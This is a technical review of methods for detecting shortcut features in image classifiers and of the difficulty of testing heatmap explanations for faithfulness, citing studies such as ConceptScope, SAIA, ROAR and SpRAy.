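Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, don't need a named attribute. They look at what would have corrected each mistake. First, they cut patches from the images that a model assigns to a class. A technique called non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the network's activations on these patches as sums of about ten recurring patterns, or concepts. Next, they take the activations $a$ for a misclassified image and move them a step in the direction that reduces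 the loss:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $d$ is the size of the step. The network's parameters stay as they are. If the network mistook a waterbird for a landbird, the step might add a concept such as "sea". If it mistook a landbird for a waterbird, the step might remove that concept. A concept's bias score for a class is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{FN} + E_{FP}\right)$$

where $E_{FN}$ is the net share of missed images on which the step adds the concept, and $E_{FP}$ is the net share of false alarms on which the step removes it. A concept with rates of 70% and 80% would score 0.75.

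On Waterbirds, the patches for concepts with scores above 0.55 showed mostly background. When Vitry and colleagues removed these concepts from the activations, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave 43.7%, so the improvement depended on which concepts were removed.

In CelebA, the known shortcut for blond hair is gender, but the concepts the method picked out were only weakly correlated with it. Judging by their patches, these concepts seemed to represent the length and shape of the hair. Removing these concepts still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Hair length may be a stand-in for gender, or it may be a partly separate shortcut that the dataset has no label for. Editing the hair in the photographs would help decide between these explanations, but Vitry and colleagues changed only the activations.

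The scoring relies on the assumption that a misclassified waterbird still looks like a waterbird and lacks only the usual background. This is doubtful when the bird is blurred or partly hidden. The method also needs enough misclassified images. For models that make few errors, Vitry and colleagues suggest stress tests or images from a different source, but designing a stress test requires some idea of what might go wrong.

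### Building a list of candidates automatically

Choi and Lim's method, ConceptScope, finds candidate shortcuts in CLIP's representation of images. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the representation of each image patch using a much larger set of units, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive. Each unit then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand or a necklace. A language model describes each unit in words.

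To decide which concepts belong to a class, ConceptScope hides the region where a concept appears and measures how far CLIP's score for the class falls. It also hides everything else and measures how much of the score remains. If the score for "sea turtle" is 0.30 for a whole image, 0.20 without the shell and 0.24 for the shell alone, the two ratios are 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and 0.24/0.30 = 0.8, and their average is 1.15. Concepts with an unusually high average count as part of the class, and the others count as context. A context concept that is unusually strong in the images of a class counts as a bias.

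ConceptScope found that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% show an underwater scene. It also found that mannequins tend to appear with necklaces and that, in a collection of scenes, ice rinks are associated with New York City. The average class had 2.45 such biases, though this number depends on the threshold Choi and Lim chose.

These are associations in the data, and a given model may not use them. Choi and Lim also sorted test images by whether the core and bias concepts were strong or weak. Across 34 networks, accuracy tended to be highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. This would be expected if the networks relied on the bias concepts, but images with a weak bias concept may be harder for other reasons.

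Because ConceptScope uses CLIP as the judge, it may also classify a shortcut as a core feature if CLIP relies on the same shortcut. For example, CLIP models got better at recognising cartons when researchers added a watermark. Hiding a watermark might therefore lower CLIP's score for "carton", and ConceptScope could then count the watermark as part of the class.

Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope with three methods that analyse a classifier's failures, using benchmarks with known biases. Each method had to retrieve ten test images that contained a particular spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, ConceptScope and two of the others retrieved only correct images. On the strongest-bias version of NICO++, a benchmark of objects in different surroundings, 74% of the images ConceptScope retrieved were correct, compared with 24% to 65% for the others. These figures measure how many of the retrieved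 images were correct, not how many of a dataset's unknown biases the method would find.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses captions to find candidate shortcuts in models that match images to text. One model writes a caption for each image in a set, such as photographs of people, and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The model under audit then ranks the images by how well they match a query. SPELUNKA reports anything that the captions mention significantly more or less often for the top-ranked images than for the whole set.

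In the model AIMv2's top results for the query "person", the share of Asian women was 19 percentage points higher than in the whole set, and the share of smiling people was 12 points higher. Parent and colleagues checked 15 such associations on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction. This suggests that the associations come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

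Captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a caption mentions a feature that is present, and $\beta$ the probability that it mentions one that is absent. If $\Delta$ is the difference in the feature's frequency between the top results and the whole set, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

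With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 10 points. The observed difference has the right direction as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. If captions never mention a feature, such as a trace of file compression, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0, so the observed difference is 0 however large the true difference is. The derivation also assumes that the error rates are the same for the top results as for the rest. If the captioning model detects smiles more readily in the kind of picture that the other model ranks highly, the captions could show a difference that doesn't exist.

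Parent and colleagues also write that SPELUNKA recovers the known background shortcut in Waterbirds. Their evidence is that words such as "ocean" and "trees" appear often in what it extracts from the test images. This shows that the captions include the backgrounds, which is necessary for finding the shortcut, but it doesn't show that a model relies on the backgrounds.

### Agents that run their own experiments

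An AI agent can both propose a candidate shortcut and carry out the intervention test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user gives SAIA a vision model and something the model should recognise, such as a teddy bear. SAIA can look up which images get the highest scores, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the vision model's response. It tests one hypothesis after another this way until it settles on a description of what the model relies on.

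SAIA then checks the description. A second copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures, one showing the teddy bear with the supposed feature and one showing it without. An image generator produces the pictures, and the vision model scores them. In one case, SAIA's hypothesis was that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings, but the highest scores went to pictures of children handling the bear, so SAIA revised the hypothesis and started again. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

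Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models they had built with 18 kinds of reliance, so they knew the right answer for each one. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that checks for a condition. For example, a bird detector that relies on beaches gives its full score only if the bird is on a beach, and a lower score otherwise. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' responses better than those of three simpler methods, and improved with more rounds. When a language model judged which description was closer to the truth, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time for strong reliance, where 50% would mean no difference.

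SAIA did worse on models with unusual biases, such as one that recognised aprons only on men. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit which hypotheses it generates and may lead to confirmation bias. Shortcuts that a developer is least likely to guess may therefore also be harder for an agent to find.

Another ten models were built with two features each. Five gave a full score only if both features were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both features in four of them. The other five required only one of the two features, and SAIA identified both in one of them. An older agent without the self-check never found both.

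The second kind of model is harder because a description that covers only half of the answer can already look right. Suppose a bench detector gives a full score to wooden benches and to any bench on a beach, but SAIA's description mentions only wood. The check might use ten pictures of wooden benches and ten of metal ones. If one of the metal benches is on a beach, the description is still right for 19 of the 20 pictures, and the search stops. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues likewise think SAIA probably stops once it has found one feature.

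Real classifiers may well have several shortcuts that can substitute for one another. The networks trained on UrbanCars, for example, lost far more accuracy when the background and the second object were both misleading than when only one was.

SAIA also found that two widely used models rely on context or viewpoint. CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and gave higher scores to cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. In each case, the model's scores rose when the feature was present and fell when it was absent. However, pictures generated from different prompts can differ in more than the named feature, so comparing each picture with an edited copy would give stronger evidence.

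Whether these findings are a problem depends on the task. A teacher outside a classroom may look like anyone else, so the classroom is useful evidence. But a car that is worse at detecting people when they cross the road away from a crosswalk is dangerous.

Current language models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so SAIA's scores probably understate what an agent could do today. A better agent would think of more hypotheses and run better experiments, but it would still have to decide when to stop.

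### Confirming one shortcut and ruling out the rest

One good experiment can confirm that a network relies on bird feeders, because the claim is about one feature. Showing that the network has no other shortcuts would require ruling out every other feature, including those that no search has identified as a possible shortcut. A search that finds no more shortcuts is evidence that none exist only to the extent that it would have found them if they did.

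The relevant measure is recall, the share of existing shortcuts that a method finds. Researchers can calculate it for SAIA's constructed models because they built the shortcuts into them. For an ordinary network trained on ordinary photographs, nobody knows how many shortcuts exist. Recall on constructed models is a good estimate for ordinary networks only if natural shortcuts are about as easy to find. That may not hold, because a scanner's effect on contrast is much harder to put into words than a beach or an apron.

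Benchmarks with natural images have a similar problem. Scoring the gradient probes on CelebA by whether they found gender would count the hair-length concepts as errors, even though removing them made the model fairer. A concept that isn't on a benchmark's list of known shortcuts may be a false alarm or a real shortcut missing from the list.

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population without seeing every fish, and a similar method might seem to work here. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ shortcuts, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

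$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one search finds 40 shortcuts, another finds 30, and 20 of them are the same, the capture-recapture estimate is 60 shortcuts in total. The two searches found 50 different ones, so about ten would remain. But the method assumes that all shortcuts are about equally likely to be found, and that finding one in the first search doesn't make it more likely to be found in the second. If both searches depend on people recognising what they see, there could be a hundred more shortcuts that people can't see, and the estimate would still be 60. Combining different kinds of search would help, but the estimate would still leave out shortcuts that none of them can detect.

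The shortcuts these methods miss can still be important, because a shortcut can strongly affect a model and be hard for people to see. The pneumonia network, for example, had other clues to the hospital besides the visible metal token.

An incomplete list of shortcuts is still useful. Neuhaus and colleagues used theirs to remove the contribution of known spurious features from a network's class scores. This reduced the network's dependence on those features without retraining and with almost no loss of test accuracy. If a hospital learns from an audit that the camera predicts the diagnosis, it can collect more balanced images before training a model. One confirmed shortcut that would harm patients is enough reason to reject a model.

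These searches have helped researchers identify many of the spurious features that well-studied models, such as the ImageNet networks, rely on, and researchers could find more. But they don't have a complete list or a way to tell how much of it is missing.

Approving a model is harder than rejecting one, because when a search finds few shortcuts, the model may have few or the search may have missed some. Developers can get some assurance without identifying the shortcuts by measuring accuracy at hospitals that contributed no training data. This test can reveal the effect of unknown shortcuts, but only if those shortcuts fail at the hospitals tested.

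## Why natural images offer no ground truth for testing explanations

A heatmap can point to a shortcut that nobody has listed as a candidate. To find out how often heatmaps succeed, researchers would have to compare them with the features that models use. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is impossible on natural datasets. Their argument needs three premises: a valid test has to measure faithfulness, nobody knows all the features that a model trained on natural images uses, and no indirect measure can replace that knowledge.

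Researchers can test explanations against the spurious correlations they have already found. They know about the watermark on ImageNet's carton images, for example, so they can check whether a heatmap highlights it. They can't run this check for correlations nobody has found, which are the ones developers need heatmaps for.

### Why overlap with the object is the wrong test

The easiest way to score a heatmap is to compare it with an outline of the object. The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total score that lies inside.

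Suppose a bird classifier takes 80% of its evidence from the trees behind the bird. A faithful heatmap would put about 80% of its total relevance on the trees, so its relevance mass accuracy would be about 20%. A program that traced the most prominent object in each picture might score 90% without examining the classifier.

Human judges can also reject a correct explanation. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine X-rays in which every tumour image has a small cross at the bottom. If the model uses the cross, a correct heatmap highlights it, but a user who expects the heatmap to highlight the tumour will rate it as bad. Outlines and human ratings both measure plausibility, which is how well a heatmap matches what people expect. Zhou and colleagues add that SmoothGrad's inventors presented its cleaner maps as an improvement, although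 it isn't clear that a faithful map should be smooth.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared the two properties on 3,064 brain scans in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained one network only to tell three types of tumour apart, and another to also produce heatmaps that stayed consistent when a scan was cropped or flipped. The extra requirement raised the pointing-game score from 27% to 36% and relevance mass accuracy from 11% to 18%. On three tests of faithfulness, which remove or restore parts of the image, one score improved slightly, one got slightly worse and one didn't change.

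The low overlap may have accurately reflected what the networks used. Earlier research had shown that information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain a scan shows, predicts the tumour type in this dataset. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right on more than 94% of scans, yet the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. We can't tell from the outlines whether the heatmaps were wrong or the networks were using something other than the tumour.

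### Unknown or ill-defined

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two notions of ground truth: the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data, and the features that influence the model's output, including spurious ones. Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires the second.

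A ground truth about the data and a ground truth about the model can conflict even when the model makes no mistakes. In the suppressor example, the skin around the mole is unrelated to the diagnosis, so a ground truth about the data would exclude it, but the model's output depends on it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* found in simulations that various explanation methods gave importance to suppressors. That would be an error for someone studying the disease, but it accurately describes the model.

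Domeniconi and colleagues go further and call ground truth on real-world datasets "fundamentally ill-defined", because explanations depend on the model, nobody knows a model's biases in advance, and those biases may differ from human intuition. These are reasons to call the ground truth unknown rather than ill-defined. Laying a particular watermark over a particular picture changes the network's probability for "carton" by a definite amount, even if nobody has measured it.

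The importance of a feature is ill-defined unless someone specifies which change to consider. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the features named by the explanation remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed, and a large fall is good.

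Suppose an X-ray has two identical stamps, and a network's probability of cancer depends on what is visible:

| Visible | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| Tissue and at least one stamp | 95% |
| At least one stamp, no tissue | 80% |
| Tissue only | 60% |

One explanation highlights the left stamp and another highlights the tissue. The probability falls by 15 points if only the left stamp is kept and by 35 if only the tissue is kept, so the stamp scores better on sufficiency. Removing the left stamp has no effect, because the right one is still there, while removing the tissue lowers the probability by 15 points, so the tissue scores better on comprehensiveness.

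The table describes the network's behaviour completely, so the disagreement can't come from missing knowledge. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that the choice of criterion has to be justified by the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for shortcuts would want the explanation to mention the stamp, since it can produce a confident cancer prediction even with no tissue in the image.

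### Deletion tests

Without a list of the features a model uses, researchers usually use proxy measures. In a deletion test, they remove the pixels that a heatmap scores highest and measure how far the model's output falls. They treat a steep fall as evidence that the heatmap is accurate.

Zhou and colleagues give a simple case in which this test fails. A model outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is active, and both are active. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so the first one removed appears to be unimportant. Removing the second drops the output to 0, so the test attributes the entire change to that input, even though both have exactly the same role in the model.

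Deleting pixels also produces images unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original network probably failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures. The drop in accuracy in a deletion test combines this effect with the effect of losing pixels that matter.

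The result can also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value.

Some proxies give good scores to absurd heatmaps. One called Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap, which darkens low-scoring regions, and measures how much the model's confidence falls. A smaller fall is better. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a heatmap with the maximum score everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect result. A composite measure, ADCC, adds a penalty for highlighting too much. But on 1,000 ImageNet images, a heatmap with a score of 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well on ADCC as real methods.

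Other proxies are better. The absurd maps scored low on ROAD, which compares the effect of removing the highest-scoring pixels with that of removing the lowest-scoring ones. They also scored low on ARCC, Domeniconi and colleagues' own measure, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD.

To find which measure best tracked the quality of a heatmap, one study used images of coloured shapes on busy backgrounds that had no relation to the shape. Networks trained on these images named about 99% of the shapes correctly. The measure ARCC agreed best with the known locations of the shapes. This ground truth assumes that a network uses the whole shape, but it might recognise a triangle from one corner. Nobody can check whether ARCC is equally reliable on photographs, where the background often predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues accept that evaluations on natural data have to use proxies, but recommend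 first calibrating those proxies on data with a known answer.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem that altered images differ from those a network was trained on. They replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, train new networks from scratch, and measure their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy counts as a sign of better heatmaps. By this measure, Gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better.

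But ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one the heatmaps explain. Zhou and colleagues consider a model that uses only feature $x_1$, although another feature, $x_2$, predicts the label equally well. Without $x_1$, the new network learns to use $x_2$ and reaches the same accuracy, so ROAR gives a poor score to a heatmap that correctly highlights only $x_1$. A heatmap that highlighted both features would score better, even though the original model ignores $x_2$. ROAR therefore comes closer to measuring which pixels carry information about the label than which ones the model uses.

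Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They remove pixels in several stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. This helps if $x_2$ is removed at some stage, but a faithful heatmap need not rank $x_2$ above the other pixels that the model ignores.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that blurring a heatmap tends to improve its ROAR score. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it lowered the retrained networks' accuracy, which raises the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with a version of ROAD.

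The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were missing at random, but only 28% when the missing half was one randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depends on the model. A large rectangle can hide most of the bird, while scattered gaps leave its shape visible. A blurred heatmap also removes pixels in larger patches.

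### Measuring reliance directly

Developers may not know which features a trained network relies on, even though they can read every parameter and run the network on as many altered images as they like.

For a named feature, this objection is right. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that repeated queries can detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided its output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$. If the tester tries $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$, the chance of detecting an effect larger than $\varepsilon$ is at least

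$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries give a 92% chance. Ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require about 20,000 queries, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

Larger edits bring back the problem of strange images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that removing something from a natural image means putting something else in its place, which can leave artefacts or produce an image unlike any in the training data. Their framework builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts. A program can draw a bird without its beak and show the true background behind it, which a photographer can't do in the same way with a real bird. The training images also include birds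 with missing parts, so the network has already seen incomplete birds.

Control edits reduce this problem. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses an AI image editor to remove an object from each picture shown to a model that takes both images and text. As a control, the editor also processed 500 pictures with the instruction to preserve their content. Removing an object shifted the model's answers by about 0.06 more than the control did, on a scale from 0 to 1, so general side effects of the editor don't explain the whole shift. But the editor has to invent a background only when it removes something, so the control doesn't cover mistakes in that background.

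Interactions between features also complicate testing. In the X-ray with two stamps, a tester would have to remove both to see that the network uses them. Any intervention test still requires someone to name the feature first.

### Proofs in place of tests

Some explanation methods have mathematical guarantees. The Shapley value, for instance, is the only way to divide a payoff that satisfies a short list of reasonable-sounding axioms. If those axioms captured what an explanation should be, nobody would need to compare Shapley-based explanations with a ground truth.

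Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods with two such properties. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the image $x$ and its average output for a set of reference inputs $X$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

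For such methods, they prove that a user cannot in general tell from a feature's score how the model responds to changes in that feature near the image. Any rule for deciding from the score whether a model is sensitive to the feature has a guaranteed rate of correct answers for sensitive models and another for insensitive models, and the two add up to no more than 100%, a total that a coin flip also reaches.

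A model with one input shows why. Let $b$ be the brightness of a stamp, from 0 in a black reference image to 1 in the real image. Compare the models

$$f(b) = 0.5, \qquad g(b) = 0.5 + b(1-b)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0.5 at $b = 0$ and at $b = 1$, so any complete method must give the stamp a score of 0 in both. But if the stamp fades slightly to $b = 0.9$, the output of $g$ rises to 0.59 while that of $f$ stays the same. A user who took the score of 0 to mean that the stamp doesn't matter would be wrong about $g$.

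The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models that a flexible class such as neural networks can represent, and networks trained on real data may not be as bad. It also concerns only small changes to the image. If the question is what happens when the stamp turns completely black, 0 is the right answer for both models. The theorem doesn't cover Gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reveals sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

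They also tested whether the scores could identify pixels whose values strongly affect the output of trained networks, using three collections of small images. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. This is evidence that the problem extends beyond specially constructed models. But a stamp covers many pixels, so a heatmap can be unreliable for single pixels and still highlight the correct corner.

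Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for data in tables. They call an explanation informative if the set of models compatible with it is less complex than the set compatible with the prediction alone. Gradients aren't informative if we know only that the model's output varies smoothly enough to have them. They become informative if we also know that the output changes slowly and without sharp bends. A guarantee about an explanation method therefore requires some knowledge of the model.

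Shapley's axioms do not select a single method either. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. Suppose a stamp and a metal token always appear together, and a network uses only the stamp. One version fills in a missing stamp independently of the token and gives the stamp all the credit. The other infers the stamp from the token and gives each half. The paper concludes that the choice depends on the application. The first version is better for finding what a network relies on, because it gives the token no credit, but the axioms do not establish this preference.

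Desirable properties of explanations can be incompatible. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Using an axiom as a test doesn't help either, because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods that satisfy completeness automatically pass a test for it.

### Agreement among methods

If several methods highlight the same corner of an X-ray, it seems unlikely that they are all wrong. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) argues this for methods prone to different kinds of error. *XALIGN* (2026) likewise treats agreement as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique.

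Agreement between methods is stronger evidence if the methods fail independently. If three methods each miss a stamp 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they fail for the same reason, all three will miss it in 20% of cases, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than the result of one method.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that pass scores backwards through the network using modified rules, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Seven shared the error of being largely insensitive to the network's later layers, where it makes its final decision. For a picture of a cat and a dog, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

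For several of these methods, the cause is that the rule multiplies the scores at each layer by a table of non-negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long chain of such multiplications produces nearly the same pattern regardless of the starting scores. Two of these methods may therefore agree only because they share this arithmetic.

Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP don't have this flaw, so agreement between methods from different families is better evidence. But such methods can still share other errors. Suppose a network recognises one hospital by a black bar at the edge of its X-rays. Integrated Gradients with a black reference image gives every pixel in the bar a score of 0, because those pixels are the same in the reference and the X-ray. LIME also misses the bar if it hides patches by painting them black. Both methods would then give the same wrong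 result, that the bar doesn't matter.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested saliency methods on artificial data whose labels follow logical rules built from "and" and "or", so they knew which inputs a correct classification requires. None of the methods captured all the necessary information in every scenario.

### Named features and general accuracy

Researchers can therefore test explanations directly on natural images, one feature at a time. If an intervention test shows that a network relies on a feature, a heatmap for the same image should highlight it, and one clear failure to do so proves that the method can miss a shortcut. The heatmap should leave out a feature if careful tests, both alone and in combination with other features, show no effect.

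Researchers can't turn such checks into a general accuracy figure, because they don't have the full list of features that a network relies on.

Testing an explanation method on known shortcuts doesn't establish how well it finds unknown ones. Suppose researchers confirm ten shortcuts by intervention, and a method highlights nine of them. It could still highlight far fewer than 90% of the remaining shortcuts, because people tend to find shortcuts that are visible and confined to one part of the image, such as watermarks and bird feeders. If heatmaps helped to find some of the ten, the sample also favours the method under test. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by changing images and labels so that an accurate network has to use a feature they chose.

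## What is shown when a heatmap highlights a real shortcut

People often cite two classifiers as proof that explanations can find shortcuts. One told wolves from huskies by the snow, and the other recognised horses by a small tag in the corner of the picture. In both cases, the explanation highlighted a feature that the classifier used. But a highlight is evidence of a shortcut only if explanations look different for a model that doesn't use the feature.

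### Huskies and wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier. The researchers chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features extracted from them by an early layer of a Google network. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

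The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After |
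|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study shows that people can understand an accurate explanation and lose trust in a bad model because of it. No group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. More importantly, nobody saw explanations of a classifier that used the animals, so the results can't show how often LIME would highlight snow that a classifier ignores.

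The same paper includes a broader test on text. The researchers trained product-review classifiers to use at most ten words from each review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. That figure accounts for the words LIME missed but not for any irrelevant words it also highlighted. A short list of words is also much simpler than a photograph.

### The tag on the horses

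The horse case is stronger evidence because nobody had planted the shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and takes a weighted sum of them. They scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

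Lapuschkin and colleagues drew heatmaps using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

They then removed the tag, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier's output changed to "horse". The car picture is especially good evidence because it contains no horse the classifier could have recognised instead.

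The network also serves as a partial control for the heatmaps. Both classifiers received the same tagged picture, but only the heatmap of the classifier that used the tag highlighted it. The control is partial because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which could explain some of the difference.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. It starts with an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all the horse pictures, and shrinks the heatmaps to the same size. It then measures how similar they are to one another. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one possible formula for the similarity of heatmaps $h_i$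 and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Let $S$ be the table of all these similarities and $D$ a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row. SpRAy computes

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of $L$, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, indicate how many groups there are. Each well-separated group contributes an eigenvalue near 0, and the remaining eigenvalues are clearly larger.

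Suppose two heatmaps highlight the tag and two highlight the horse. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The large jump after the second value suggests two groups. An ordinary clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates. A person still has to examine each group to work out what its heatmaps have in common.

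For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding scenery in another. They highlighted the tag in the other two groups, one made up of upright pictures and the other of wide ones.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used SpRAy to find a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square pictures, so they had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips, and one group of heatmaps highlighted them. When the researchers filled the strips differently, the network's output changed strongly. They had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. This is good evidence that heatmaps can lead people to an unknown shortcut, and that people can look at heatmaps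 and miss one.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger collections by arranging the heatmaps on a two-dimensional map for people to inspect. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort pictures by whether they contained a shortcut feature, it performed poorly on complex features and on groups with very few pictures. Any errors in the heatmaps also affect SpRAy's groups. For example, if LRP highlighted every visible tag, the tagged pictures could form a separate group even for a classifier that ignored tags.

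### What people take a highlight to mean

Someone who finds a highlighted tag usually concludes that the model has learned to associate the tag with the label. This is justified only if explanation methods highlight nothing but features that are associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* defined a feature's importance as such an association. Haufe and colleagues treat the requirement as a test for explanation methods, under the name "statistical association property". A method has this property if, for every feature $x_j$ and label $y$,

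$$x_j \text{ receives importance} \;\Rightarrow\; P(y \mid x_j) \neq P(y)$$

According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient and LRP all lack this property because they can give importance to suppressors, such as the skin around a mole. A highlight can therefore be faithful and still have more than one possible cause. In one of their examples, a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance or to remove the influence of sex from another measurement. An explanation that reports only the weight doesn't show which use it is.

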